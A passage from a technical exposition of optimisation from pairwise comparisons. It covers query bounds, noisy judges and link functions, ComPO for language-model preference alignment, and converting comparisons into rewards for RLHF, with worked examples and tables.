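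Any comparison can be computed from two exact values, so the same bound applies to comparisons with 8192 in place of 4096. The accelerated method therefore has the best possible rate, up to logarithms, when A is between 32 and d², and cutting-plane methods do when A is larger. When A is between 32 and d², methods that use exact values need about d√A of them. One-bit comparisons are therefore nearly as useful as exact values for finding the optimum.

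This result also describes growth. With d = 100 and A = 400, the displayed bound is less than one value. For the same d, a separate bound by Dorn and colleagues, 5d/16, requires at least 32 values and hence at least 16 comparisons. The theorems don't show where the true minimum lies between 16 and 370,000.

The result also covers only finding a near-best option. Unlike a method that reads values, the comparison method does not reveal the objective value of the option it finds.

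### Choosing the best combination

Many choices have no gradient because they consist of picking a set of items, such as the roads in a route. Suppose that there are n items with unknown weights and that only certain sets are allowed. The judge compares two allowed sets and reports which has the lower total weight, or that they tie. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) proves that about n² comparisons, times logarithmic factors, are enough to find the allowed set with the lowest total weight, whatever the rule for which sets are allowed. With 100 items there can be 2¹⁰⁰ allowed sets, or about 10³⁰, but on the order of 10,000 comparisons, before logarithmic factors, are enough.

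The saving is possible because some answers follow from others. If item a is lighter than b, and c is lighter than d, then a and c together are lighter than b and d together, so that comparison is unnecessary. Cohen-Addad and colleagues use the fact that any collection of more than about n log n sets allows such inferences.

The theorem covers only the number of comparisons, and the computing time can be prohibitive when the underlying problem is hard. Cohen-Addad and colleagues also give fast algorithms for several standard problems. Finding the cheapest network that connects a set of towns takes about n log n comparisons, where n is the number of possible links. The usual greedy method needs only the order of the links by cost, and comparing two networks that differ by a single swap shows which of the two swapped links is cheaper. Finding the shortest path between two points takes about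 n³ comparisons between routes, where n is now the number of points.

In these problems, the judge's answers can identify the best set, but in general they do not determine the weights, even up to an overall scale. Cohen-Addad and colleagues consider ways of cutting a network in two, where a cut's value is the total weight of the links it severs. Adding a link of tiny weight changes the network but may leave every comparison between cuts the same.

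But if every link has weight 1, comparisons between cuts are enough to determine the whole network, except for a few very small networks. For example, a triangle can't be distinguished from three unconnected points. Every cut of the triangle severs two links and every cut of the unconnected points severs none, so the judge reports only ties in both cases. As with the discounted rewards in the previous section, the extra information comes from knowing in advance how the objective is built.

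### Applying comparisons to a language model's parameters

To apply these theorems directly to a language model, a developer would treat the model's parameters as the options and ask people which of two versions of the model is better. Each parameter is a dimension, so estimating a single gradient direction for a model with 7 billion parameters would take billions of human comparisons. The rankings used for InstructGPT yielded at most 1.2 million.

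Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, ran a comparison method on parameters without collecting new judgments. (They are a different group from Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong.) Their oracle compares two parameter settings using a stored pair of responses that a judge has already ranked. It picks the new setting if that makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely, and otherwise keeps the old one. Because a computer calculates these likelihoods, the developer can run as many comparisons as they like, but all the information about human preferences comes from the stored pairs. The main experiments used 100 pairs and at least 1,600 oracle calls per pair, for a total of at least 160,000 comparisons based on at most 100 human judgments, depending on how many of the pairs were ranked by people.

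ComPO is meant to avoid the side effect of DPO described earlier, in which the preferred response becomes less likely. Chen and colleagues suspected that this comes from pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model. They trained with DPO on the other pairs first, then applied ComPO to the suspected ones.

### What ComPO's theorem assumes

The basic version of ComPO makes many small random changes to the parameters, queries the oracle about each, and combines the answers into an estimated gradient direction. A general method needs at least d comparisons to estimate this direction, where d is the number of parameters. *LongTails* lists a bound of about d log d comparisons multiplied by the number of steps, for smooth costs that need not be convex. This is too many to be practical when d is in the billions.

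Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient is approximately sparse, so that most of its length comes from about s components, with s far smaller than d. The absolute values of the components must add up to no more than √s times the gradient's length. The number of comparisons per step is then proportional to s log(2d/s), plus a smaller term. If s were 1,000 and d were 7 billion, s log(2d/s) would be about 16,000, before constants. Nobody can check the assumption, because it concerns the gradient of a hidden objective f.

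Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, restate the theorem more carefully. If f is smooth, bounded below and approximately sparse in this sense, and the oracle always agrees with f, then with high probability at least one parameter setting the method visits has a gradient shorter than a chosen tolerance. The number of steps needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. This guarantee is much weaker than those for convex functions, because a short gradient can occur at a poor local optimum or a saddle point. Since f is hidden, the developer also can't tell which of the visited settings has the short gradient.

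The condition that the oracle agrees with f is harder to meet than it looks. Consider three settings of the parameters and the log-likelihoods they give to one pair of responses:

| Setting | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| a | −47 | −47 |
| b | −46 | −46 |
| c | −46.5 | −48 |

Moving from a to b makes both responses more likely, and moving back makes both less likely. The oracle rejects both moves, so f must have the same value at a and b. It also rejects both moves between b and c, so f must have the same value at b and c. But the move from a to c makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so the oracle accepts it, and f must be lower at c than at a. No function satisfies all three requirements. Any model that can adjust the two likelihoods independently, even slightly, can reach three settings like these, so no suitable f exists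 for it and the theorem doesn't apply.

### How the practical version performs

Chen and colleagues ran a modified version of the theorem's algorithm on language models. It changes only the output layer's weights, about 130 million of them in Mistral-7B, and makes 1,600 to 1,800 random changes per step. It adds up the changes, each with a plus or minus sign according to the oracle's answer, rescales the total to length one, and then sets every small entry to zero. Even if the oracle agreed perfectly with some f, 1,600 answers in 130 million dimensions would give a total almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.003. Removing small entries helps only if the gradient is concentrated in a few weights.

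The experiments give no clear sign that the sparsity assumption holds. For Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues report that 1.18% of the entries survived a cut-off of 0.00022, but about 1.2% would survive in a completely random vector of the same length and dimension. Keeping between 1% and 6% of the entries gave better benchmark scores than keeping all of them, which fits the assumption, but smaller and less noisy updates could have the same effect.

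Chen and colleagues scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's responses against a baseline's, with an adjustment for length. Adding ComPO to DPO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32.6% to 35.8% and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 24.1% to 26.2%. However, these ComPO results, from their 2025 paper, are the best of five runs. The extension reports an average of 25.0% over five runs for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the average gain was less than half the gain from the best run. With 5,400 random changes per step, the average rose to 26.5%.

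On Arena-Hard, which also uses a model as judge but doesn't adjust for length, Mistral-7B-Instruct's score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Chen and colleagues point out that its average response length had dropped from 513 to 468, and that this benchmark can favour long responses. When they used GPT-4.1 as the judge and 3,300 changes per step, adding ComPO raised the score from 10.5% to 11.2%.

In one run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ComPO moved the likelihoods of both responses in a pair in the intended direction, which DPO does not always do. The preferred response became about 3% more likely and the rejected one about 10% less likely.

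The 2026 extension adds an online version, which samples responses from the current model and takes smaller steps when the model has drifted from the reference policy. It also reuses batches of pairs that previously gave clear signals. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 15.3% with DPO, 16.2% with the original ComPO and 18.6% with both additions. On Gemma-3-4B-it, the Arena-Hard score rose from 57.7% with the original ComPO to 63.7%.

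A second theorem covers a simpler online scheme that rejects any step beyond a fixed KL limit. It bounds how far the policy falls short of the best one within the limit, in terms of the error in the reward differences that the policy implies. Chen and colleagues say the theorem does not cover the online version they tested, because that version has no fixed limit. Even for the simpler scheme, the theorem does not show that training makes the error small. The error depends on how large the true reward differences are, and ComPO's oracle never uses that information.

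## How random errors slow the search

One wrong answer can make a bisection fail. Suppose the best lens has power +1, but the patient mistakenly prefers power 0 to a slightly stronger lens. The optician then discards the upper half of the range, and the rest of the search never returns to it. A natural remedy is to ask each question several times. How well this works depends on whether the judge's accuracy stays above some fixed level or falls towards one half as the options become more alike.

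### Repeating the question

Take a bounded-error judge, with accuracy at least p, and assume that repeats are independent. After r repeats, the majority can be wrong only if the share of correct answers, which should be about p, turns out to be ½ or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

P(majority wrong) ≤ e^(−2r(p − ½)²)

For 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01, so r must be at least 2.3/(p − ½)². That is about 58 repeats when p = 0.7 and about 23,000 when p = 0.51. The bound is conservative, since a normal approximation suggests that about 30 and 13,500 repeats would be enough, but these numbers also grow as 1/(p − ½)².

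A search makes many comparisons, and 99% confidence in each would still allow thousands of errors over 370,000 of them. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, equally among the N comparisons, which requires

r ≥ ln(N/δ) / (2(p − ½)²)

In the previous section's example, normalised descent needed 370,000 comparisons. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.01, each must be made 219 times, for a total of about 81 million. N must be a limit on the number of comparisons that holds even after wrong answers, because they might lengthen the search. Richtárik and Mahran prove such a limit for their accelerated method, so with majority voting the method keeps its d√A rate, multiplied by 1/(p − ½)² and logarithmic factors.

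The optician may not know p. *Dueling Convex Optimization* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) gives a stopping rule that doesn't need it. The optician repeats a comparison until one option's share of the wins exceeds one half by more than a margin that shrinks as the answers accumulate. The number of repeats is still about 1/(p − ½)², up to a logarithmic factor, but the optician can move on sooner from pairs the patient finds easy.

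Saha and colleagues' search method is also simpler than those in the previous section. At each step it picks a random direction, compares two points a short way along it on either side of the current point, and moves a small fixed distance towards the better one. It then compares the new point with the best so far and keeps the better. Because the direction is random, the average move in 100 dimensions covers only about 8% of its length in the downhill direction. But each step needs only two comparisons, not counting repeats, instead of the hundreds or thousands needed to estimate the whole gradient direction. For smooth convex functions, the total is about dA/(p − ½)² comparisons, ignoring logarithms, which is the rate of normalised descent increased to allow for the errors.

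No scheme, even one cleverer than repetition, can remove the factor 1/(p − ½)². Jamieson and colleagues measure how much one answer helps to distinguish two candidate costs that predict opposite answers. When p is near one half, this information is proportional to (p − ½)², so the number of answers needed must grow as 1/(p − ½)².

### What κ measures

Majority voting works less well with a gap-dependent judge, because the options become more alike as the search nears the optimum. Under Jamieson and colleagues' condition, the judge's advantage over a coin flip is at least μ · gap^(κ−1) when the gap is small, so the exponent κ determines how quickly the guaranteed advantage shrinks with the gap. The guaranteed advantage is proportional to the gap when κ = 2 and to the gap's square when κ = 3. The table shows the guaranteed accuracy and the number of repeats that Hoeffding's bound requires for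 99% confidence, with μ = 0.2 for κ = 1 and μ = 1 otherwise.

| κ | Accuracy at gap 0.1 | Repeats | Accuracy at gap 0.01 | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 58 | 0.70 | 58 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 23 | 0.60 | 230 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 230 | 0.51 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 23,000 | 0.5001 | 230 million |

The usual models of human choice, Thurstone's Gaussian-noise model and the Bradley–Terry model, have κ = 2 because the advantage is roughly proportional to the gap when the gap is small. Jamieson and colleagues show that noise with a sharper peak at zero can give any κ between 1 and 2. Values above 2 describe a judge who barely responds to small differences. A patient who can't perceive differences below some threshold, and guesses when they are that small, doesn't satisfy the condition for any κ, and repeating the question doesn't help.

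Some of the methods for exact judges therefore can't be made practical for judges with random errors just by repeating each comparison and taking a majority vote. For example, the accelerated method's plane searches permit only a very small error. If LR² = 1, μ = 1 and κ = 2, it would take about 10⁴⁵ repeats to settle a comparison between two points whose values differ by that little.

### How fast the error can fall

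Jamieson and colleagues bound the excess cost after T comparisons for costs that are smooth and strongly convex. Strong convexity means that the cost curves upwards at least as much as some fixed quadratic. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| | Best any method can guarantee | What their method achieves |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | e^(−cT/d) | e^(−c√(T/d)) |
| κ > 1 | (d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) | d · (d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) |

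Here c is a positive constant that can differ between the two columns. With κ = 1, the error falls exponentially, but more slowly for their method than in the lower bound. Saha and colleagues' 2021 method matches the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors and the constant. With κ above 1, the error falls only as a power of d/T. Halving the error takes about twice as many comparisons when κ = 1.5, four times as many when κ = 2 and 16 times as many when κ = 3.

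In its line searches along random coordinates, the method repeats each comparison until the answer is clear. But two points on opposite sides of the lowest point can have equal costs, in which case the answer never becomes clear. Jamieson and colleagues therefore compare several points at once. If three points on a line are a distance h apart and the cost's curvature is at least m, strong convexity gives

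f(left) + f(right) − 2f(middle) ≥ mh²

At least one outer point must therefore have a cost mh²/2 higher than the middle one, and the judge can eventually tell that pair apart. To reach excess cost ε, the line searches have to distinguish costs that differ by about ε/d, which takes about (d/ε)^(2(κ−1)) repeats. This is where the extra factor of d in the table comes from. The method can be run without knowing κ.

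For κ = 2, the error falls as 1/√T, and using noisy values of f instead of comparisons would not improve this rate. Jamieson and colleagues prove that if every reading of f has independent noise with standard deviation σ, no method can guarantee an error that falls faster than √(dσ²/T). Checking which of two such readings is lower gives a comparison, and with Gaussian noise that comparison has κ = 2. The noise therefore causes the slow rate in T, and reducing the readings to one bit does not make it slower. With noisy readings of the gradient, the error falls as 1/T, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10 times as many readings, compared with 100 times as many for values or comparisons.

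### Why no method can be faster

The proof of the lower bound reduces the search to guessing which corner of a small cube around the starting point is the hidden optimum. The optimum is chosen from a list of at least 2^(d/8) corners that are far apart from one another. If the target excess cost is E, the cube is sized so that settling on the wrong corner gives an excess cost of about E.

All the costs inside the cube differ by no more than about E, so even the easiest comparison there may be correct with a probability of only about ½ + μE^(κ−1). One answer then carries information of about μ²E^(2(κ−1)). Picking out the right corner takes information proportional to d, so the number of answers must be at least about

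T ≈ d / (μ²E^(2(κ−1)))

Solving for E gives the bound in the table. Reaching a smaller error requires searching a smaller cube, where every answer is closer to random.

A weakness of the proof is that it allows comparisons only inside the cube, which shrinks as T grows. A real search might learn more by comparing distant options. Suppose a lens of power x gives a blur of (x − 0.1)². Powers 0 and 0.1 differ in blur by 0.01, which is hard to see, but powers −8 and +8 differ by 3.2. A patient who prefers +8 shows that the best power is above 0. This shortcut relies on the blur being symmetric about its lowest point, which an optician can't usually assume. Still, as Richtárik and Mahran note, the lower bound doesn't directly apply to methods that can compare any two points.

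*Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) also supports the 1/√T rate. It considers smooth, strongly convex costs on a fixed, bounded set of options, with link functions that include Thurstone's and Bradley–Terry. Kumagai's method makes one comparison per step, between the current point and a random nearby one. Its error falls as √(log T/T), which he shows is optimal apart from the logarithm.

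### Costs with flat bottoms

Without strong convexity, the gaps shrink faster than the error does. Suppose that the current point has excess cost ε and lies a distance D from the optimum. Convexity guarantees only that the gradient there has length at least ε/D. The two points to be compared must also be close together, about ε/(LD√d) apart, or the curvature of f could hide the slope. In a random direction the slope is typically smaller than the gradient by another factor of √d, so the gap is about

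ε² / (LdD²)

The gap in objective value between the two options being compared shrinks as ε² instead of ε. The judge's advantage over a coin flip is then proportional to ε^(2(κ−1)), and overcoming the noise takes a number of repeated comparisons proportional to the inverse square of that advantage, or ε^(−4(κ−1)).

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022) prove this rate in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*. Their method is close to the one from 2021, with random directions and small steps, but it makes a single comparison per step instead of repeating questions. It works for any link function that rises fast enough near zero. It needs about ε^(−4(κ−1)) comparisons to minimize a smooth convex function and about ε^(−2(κ−1)) if the function is also strongly convex. With κ = 2, these are ε⁻⁴ and ε⁻², and for the linear and logistic links they improve the smooth convex rate to ε⁻³.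 With a Bradley–Terry judge, which uses the logistic link, a tenfold gain in accuracy would therefore take 1,000 times as many comparisons if the function is only convex and 100 times as many if it is strongly convex.

The strongly convex rate matches Jamieson and colleagues' lower bound in its dependence on ε, but Saha and colleagues don't show that the other rates are the best possible. For merely convex costs, they guarantee only that at least one step of the search has a small expected excess cost, without identifying which step. With an exact judge, the search could keep the best point so far by comparing each new point with it, but a gap-dependent judge is least reliable on those comparisons.

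### Costs with kinks and many valleys

A neural network's loss, as a function of its parameters, is generally not convex and can have kinks where no gradient exists. In *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons*, Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi (2026) assume only that the loss f is bounded below and changes by at most L per unit of distance. They look for a Goldstein stationary point, a point where some weighted average of the gradients within distance δ has length at most ε. For the loss |x|, the gradient is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. These cancel when averaged, so points close to zero qualify. As with the guarantee for ComPO, such a point may be a poor local optimum.

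Their judge prefers y to x with probability σ((f(x) − f(y))/τ), where σ is the logistic curve or another known link function and the temperature τ sets the noise level. Write Δ for the excess cost at the start, and assume that it is at least Lδ. The number of comparisons their method needs is then about

- d²τ²Δ / (δ³ε³) when τ is large compared with Lδ
- d²L²Δ / (δε³) when τ is smaller.

In the noisy case, doubling τ quadruples the number of comparisons. Chayti and colleagues prove that in high dimensions every method needs at least a constant times d²τ²/(δ²ε²), so the dependence on d and τ cannot be improved. It is not known whether the remaining factor of Δ/(δε) is necessary.

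In the second case, a less noisy judge doesn't help. The method estimates the sizes of gaps from the judge's errors, as the next section explains, so it moves the compared points closer together until the judge errs often enough.

Methods that read values need only about dL²Δ/(δε³) readings, which is fewer by a factor of about d even in the low-noise case. Jamieson and colleagues' finding that noisy values are no better than comparisons applies when every reading has fresh noise. The faster methods read both points under the same noise, as when a programmer runs two simulations with the same random seed, so subtracting one value from the other cancels most of it. A judge's errors don't cancel this way because the judge only reports which option won.

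### What happens when the link function is wrong

Chayti and colleagues tested their method with a simulated logistic judge. In one task, they fitted a network with 49 parameters to 442 diabetes records, with a limit of 200,000 comparisons. The mean absolute error started at 1.05 and fell to between 0.63 and 0.66 at a baseline noise level and every lower level tested, but only to 0.80 at four times the baseline. When they kept the compared points at a fixed distance and cut the noise to 1/64 of the baseline, the judge almost never erred. Each estimate of a gap then took about 30,000 comparisons, and the method reached the limit after seven steps with no improvement.

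They also tested the method with a wrong model of the judge. The method used the logistic curve at the baseline noise level, while the answers came from a Gaussian link or from a logistic judge with twice or half the noise. The final error differed by at most 0.1 from the 0.68 reached with the correct link.

This result is mildly reassuring, but a change of 0.1 is more than a quarter of the total improvement, and the test used only mildly incorrect link functions. For small gaps, a wrong temperature multiplies every estimate by about the same factor, which changes the length of the steps but not their direction. The Gaussian curve had the same slope at zero as the logistic one, and none of the incorrect link functions favoured one kind of option over another.

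Knowing the link may not matter much in practice. In a separate comparison on the diabetes task, with 1/32 of the baseline noise, a method that steps towards the winner, as in Saha and colleagues' 2021 paper, reached an error of 0.493. The better of Chayti and colleagues' two methods reached 0.503, and a method that used exact values reached 0.489. Chayti and colleagues caution that differences below about 0.02, which include all of these, are not significant.

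### The premise of independent errors

All these results assume that errors don't persist from one answer to the next. Kumagai assumes that each comparison is independent of the others, and Chayti and colleagues assume the same of repeated questions. Richtárik and Mahran make the slightly weaker assumption that each answer is correct with probability at least p, whatever the earlier answers were. Even after a run of mistakes, the next answer must be wrong with probability at most 1 − p.

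If the premise fails, repetition can be worth very little. Suppose that a patient is correct 70% of the time but remembers each answer and repeats it. The majority of 58 answers is then correct 70% of the time, just like the first answer alone. Weaker dependence also does a lot of damage. If any two answers to the same question have correlation c, the share of correct answers among r repeats varies as much as it would among

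r / (1 + (r − 1)c)

independent ones. With c = 0.1, 58 repeats are worth fewer than nine independent answers, and no number of repeats is worth more than ten. The calculation that turned p = 0.7 into 99% confidence no longer holds.

The theorems can't show whether real judges meet this condition, and Chayti and colleagues' experiments don't test it, because their simulated judge draws every answer independently. The 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers doesn't settle it either, because that rate compares different people on the same pair, while the condition concerns what happens when the developer asks again. A developer could test this by giving the same judge the same pairs on separate occasions and checking whether the mistakes recur.

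Some errors would probably recur if the same question were asked again. A person who misreads a technical answer may well misread it a second time. A language model that always outputs its most probable verdict gives the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt, so repeating the question adds no information. Sampling the verdict at random makes the answers vary but doesn't remove a lasting bias, such as a preference for longer responses. Asking different people may make the errors more independent, but those people may also want different things.

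## How random errors can reveal the size of a preference

The mistakes that slow a search also give information about the size of a preference, which exact answers lack. Suppose a patient compares the same two lenses 1,000 times. An exact judge picks the better lens every time, whether the difference in blur is large or tiny. A Bradley–Terry judge picks it about 731 times if the difference is 1 and about 953 times if the difference is 3. The optician can therefore estimate the size of the difference from the number of mistakes.

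Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference gives

u(a) − u(b) = ln[P(a beats b) / P(b beats a)]

The right-hand side is the log-odds of winning. If a wins 800 of 1,000 comparisons, its odds are 4 to 1 and the estimated difference is ln 4, or 1.39.

The estimated preferences for a over b and for b over c have to add up to the one for a over c, so the developer can test the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that a beats b 70% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time. The odds are 7/3 and 4, so a's odds against c should be their product, 28/3, and a should beat c 90.3% of the time. A clearly different rate would mean that the judge doesn't follow the model.

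### How far the method reaches

The estimate depends on upsets, in which the worse option wins, and these quickly become rare as the difference grows. An option better by 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one better by 15 about once in 3.3 million. In 1,000 comparisons, either would probably win every time. The estimated difference would then be infinite, and the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true difference is above about 5.8.

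The table shows how many comparisons of a single pair it takes to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1.

| True difference | The better option loses | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (tie) | 400 |
| 3 | once in 21 | 2,200 |
| 5 | once in 149 | 15,000 |
| 10 | once in 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 15 | once in 3.3 million | 327 million |

A developer can measure a large difference with fewer comparisons by splitting it into smaller ones. If nine intermediate options divide a difference of 10 into ten steps of 1, measuring every step and adding the results takes about 51,000 comparisons instead of 2.2 million. But the developer has to find those options, and any consistent error in the ten estimates adds up too. Chayti and colleagues' method also estimates differences from upsets.

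### Why the link function matters

The developer can recover a difference in u this way only if the judge's probability of choosing each option depends on that difference alone, the judge's errors are independent from one comparison to the next, and the developer knows the link function. A lower bound on the judge's accuracy, as in the bounded-error model, isn't enough.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that if the link function is unknown, even exact win rates may not determine the best policy. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions that lead to three possible outcomes. The judge prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability 0.7, outcome 2 to outcome 3 with probability 0.8, and outcome 1 to outcome 3 with probability 0.903. Both the logistic link function and a piecewise linear one fit these rates. The piecewise linear function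 has slope 1 until the difference in reward reaches 0.3, and slope 0.516 after that.

Action b always leads to outcome 2. Action a leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 with probability 0.39. With the utility of outcome 2 set to zero, the two links give:

| Link | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Average for action a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
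| Two straight lines | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 |

Action b is better under the logistic link and action a is better under the other. (The paper's proof prints 0.61 and 0.39 the other way round, which makes b better under both links, but the lemma holds with the numbers above.)

The harm in this example is small because the links disagree only when the probability of outcome 1 is between about 0.60 and 0.62, where the two actions are nearly equal in value under either link. A second lemma covers a much worse case, in which the link is a step function, so the judge makes no errors. The judge always prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. Utilities of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these answers, as do 1, 0 and −0.5. If action a now gives outcomes 1 and 3 with equal probability, it averages −0.25 under the first set of utilities and +0.25 under the second. As in the earlier choice between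 a safe and a risky action, the ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which action is better.

Not knowing the scale of the link is less serious if its shape is known. Doubling every utility doesn't change how policies rank by average utility. The scale does matter in RLHF, because doubling the reward has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β, the weight of the KL penalty.

### From comparisons to ordinary reinforcement learning

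When the developer knows the link, Wang and colleagues can convert comparisons into the numerical rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning uses. They put an interface between the learning algorithm and the judge. It stores one baseline run of the task, generated by a random policy, and a set of candidate reward functions that the developer considers possible. When the algorithm requests the reward for a new run, the interface works as follows:

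1. If all the remaining candidates nearly agree on how much better the new run is than the baseline, return that difference without asking the judge.
2. Otherwise, ask the judge to compare the two runs many times, and invert the link at the observed win rate to estimate the difference.
3. Discard the candidates that fit the estimates so far badly, and return the new estimate as the reward.

Measuring every reward relative to the baseline run subtracts the same constant from all of them, which doesn't change which policy is best. Wang and colleagues prove that an algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards needs no more runs with this interface than with the true rewards. The number of questions the judge must answer depends on how complex the set of candidates is and does not grow with the number of runs. They conclude that RLHF may be no harder than standard reinforcement learning.

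That conclusion depends on the slope of the link. The number of questions is proportional to 1/α², where α is the smallest slope over the range of possible differences. For the logistic curve, α shrinks exponentially as the range grows. If differences can be as large as 10, 1/α² is about 485 million. Wang and colleagues note this problem and conjecture that a more local measure of the slope could replace α. Using one fixed baseline doesn't help, because a good run may beat a random one almost every time.

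The interface also needs independent answers to repeated questions. In theory, a judge who follows the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings could give several at once by ranking a list with many copies of the same two runs. Wang and colleagues doubt that a real person would rank the copies independently.

### Improving a policy without a reward model

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) also inverts a known link but never fits a reward function. Its method changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and runs the task with both the old and the new policy. A panel of judges compares the two runs, and the method converts the fraction of judges who prefer the new policy's run into a difference in reward. The average difference over many pairs of runs estimates how much better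 the new policy is. The method then moves the parameters along the random direction in proportion to this estimate, reversing direction if the estimate is negative.

The method limits how close a win rate can be to 0 or 1, since a unanimous panel would otherwise imply an infinite difference. With M judges per pair, the estimated difference can be off by about 1/√M even on average. The method divides this estimate by the size of the change in parameters, so the change can't be too small or it will magnify the error too much.

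Zhang and Ying prove that the method finds a policy at which the gradient of average reward has length about ε, using on the order of

d⁸H³ / ε¹⁰

comparisons, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of parameters and H the number of steps in a run. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by about 1,000. Like the other guarantees for non-convex objectives, this one allows the method to stop at a poor local optimum.

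The method did much better in practice than this bound suggests, though on a very small problem. Zhang and Ying simulated an agent on a 5-by-5 grid whose moves went the wrong way 40% of the time. Each update used a million answers, from 1,000 simulated judges for each of 1,000 pairs of runs. With Bradley–Terry judges, the final policy earned an average of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for RLHF with a reward model, with an uncertainty of about 0.09 on each figure. When the judges followed a different link, the method used the correct link and earned 2.13. RLHF still assumed Bradley–Terry and earned 1.72, so the wrong link hurt RLHF's performance little, if at all, in this task.

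### The comparison gradient

A developer who doesn't know the link can still learn a good deal about sizes if the options vary continuously. Chen and colleagues, the group that includes Scheinberg and Xiong, assume only that the link is smooth and has some positive slope γ where the difference is zero. They define the comparison gradient, G(x), as the gradient of the probability that the judge prefers x to a nearby point y, as y moves away from x. By the chain rule,

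G(x) = γ∇f(x)

In the standard Bradley–Terry model, γ is ¼. The probability that the judge prefers a short step of length h straight downhill to staying at x is about ½ + h · ‖G(x)‖. For example, if G(x) has length 0.5, the judge prefers a step of length 0.1 about 55% of the time.

The comparisons can't reveal γ, because doubling the cost and halving the judge's sensitivity to differences leaves every win rate the same. But γ is the same at every point, so the comparisons reveal how steep f is at one point relative to another. This is enough to distinguish two of the costs that exact comparisons could not, f₁ = r and f₂ = log(r + 1), where r is the distance from the origin. Under f₁, the comparison gradient has the same length at r = 0.5 and r = 4. Under f₂, it is 3.3 times as long at r = 0.5 as at r = 4.

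Adding up G along a path from a to b gives γ · [f(b) − f(a)], so the comparisons determine every difference in f up to one common factor. This is consistent with the result of Wang and colleagues, whose example has only three outcomes and nothing in between. With a continuous range of options, a developer can add up tiny differences to get a large one, and for tiny differences only the slope of the link at zero matters.

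To estimate G(x), Chen and colleagues pick a random direction u of length one, compare x with x + hu, and record C = 1 if the judge prefers x and C = −1 otherwise. The estimate is the average of

(d / 2h) · C · u

over many random directions. For small h, the average value of C is about 2γh times the slope of f in direction u. Multiplying by du/(2h) leaves γ times the slope times du, which averages to γ∇f(x) over all directions. The calculation uses neither the link nor γ.

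Increasing h reduces the random error in the estimate, because the judge's answers become more informative, but it also increases the bias caused by the curvature of f. If the gradient of f changes at a limited rate, the bias is proportional to h, and reducing the typical error to ε takes on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons. If the second derivatives also change at a limited rate, the bias is proportional to h² when h is small, and on the order of d²/ε³ comparisons are enough. In ten dimensions, with h = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the estimate takes 500,000 comparisons if the bias is at most ε/2. By contrast, Zhang and Li's routine, which finds the gradient's direction but not its length, needs 91 exact comparisons to find that direction to within 0.1 in ten dimensions.

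Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates in d and ε, even if it knows the link. Their proof uses functions that are nearly linear around x but, further away, bend back towards their value at x. All the values of such a function lie close together, so every comparison is nearly a coin flip. The rates also match those for estimating a gradient from noisy values of f.

The upper bounds require a limit on how steep f can be. For any fixed set of random draws, T yes-or-no answers can produce at most 2^T different estimates. If the slope could be any number, some slopes would be far from all of these estimates.

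Chen and colleagues use the estimator for gradient descent. With about d²/ε⁶ comparisons on average, or d²/ε⁵ under the stronger smoothness condition, the search visits a point where G has length at most ε. At such a point, the judge prefers any short step of length h with probability at most about ½ + εh. This guarantee is about the judge's answers and can be stated without choosing units for f.

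### How label flips distort sizes

Some errors have nothing to do with the size of the difference. A labeler may click the wrong button, for example, or a program may swap two labels. Suppose that a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the better response with probability p, and that a fraction q of the labels are then reversed at random. The better response's recorded win rate is

(1 − q)p + q(1 − p) = q + (1 − 2q)p

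If the developer doesn't know about the flips and takes the log-odds of this rate, the estimated differences will be too small. With 10% flips:

| True difference | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 2.20 |

The recorded win rate can't exceed 90%, so the estimate can't exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. The order of the responses is still correct, and a developer who needs only the order can treat the flips as bounded errors. But the flips shrink large differences far more than small ones, which can make a bad gamble look good.

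Suppose response A is better than B by 2, and C is worse than B by 5. A policy that writes A 65% of the time and C 35% is worse than always writing B, by 0.45 on average. A developer who compares A and C only with B, and doesn't allow for the flips, would estimate that the mixed policy is better by 0.17. Comparing A directly with C would reveal the error, because the estimated difference would be 2.2, while the other two estimates add up to 3.6.

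### Correcting for a known flip rate

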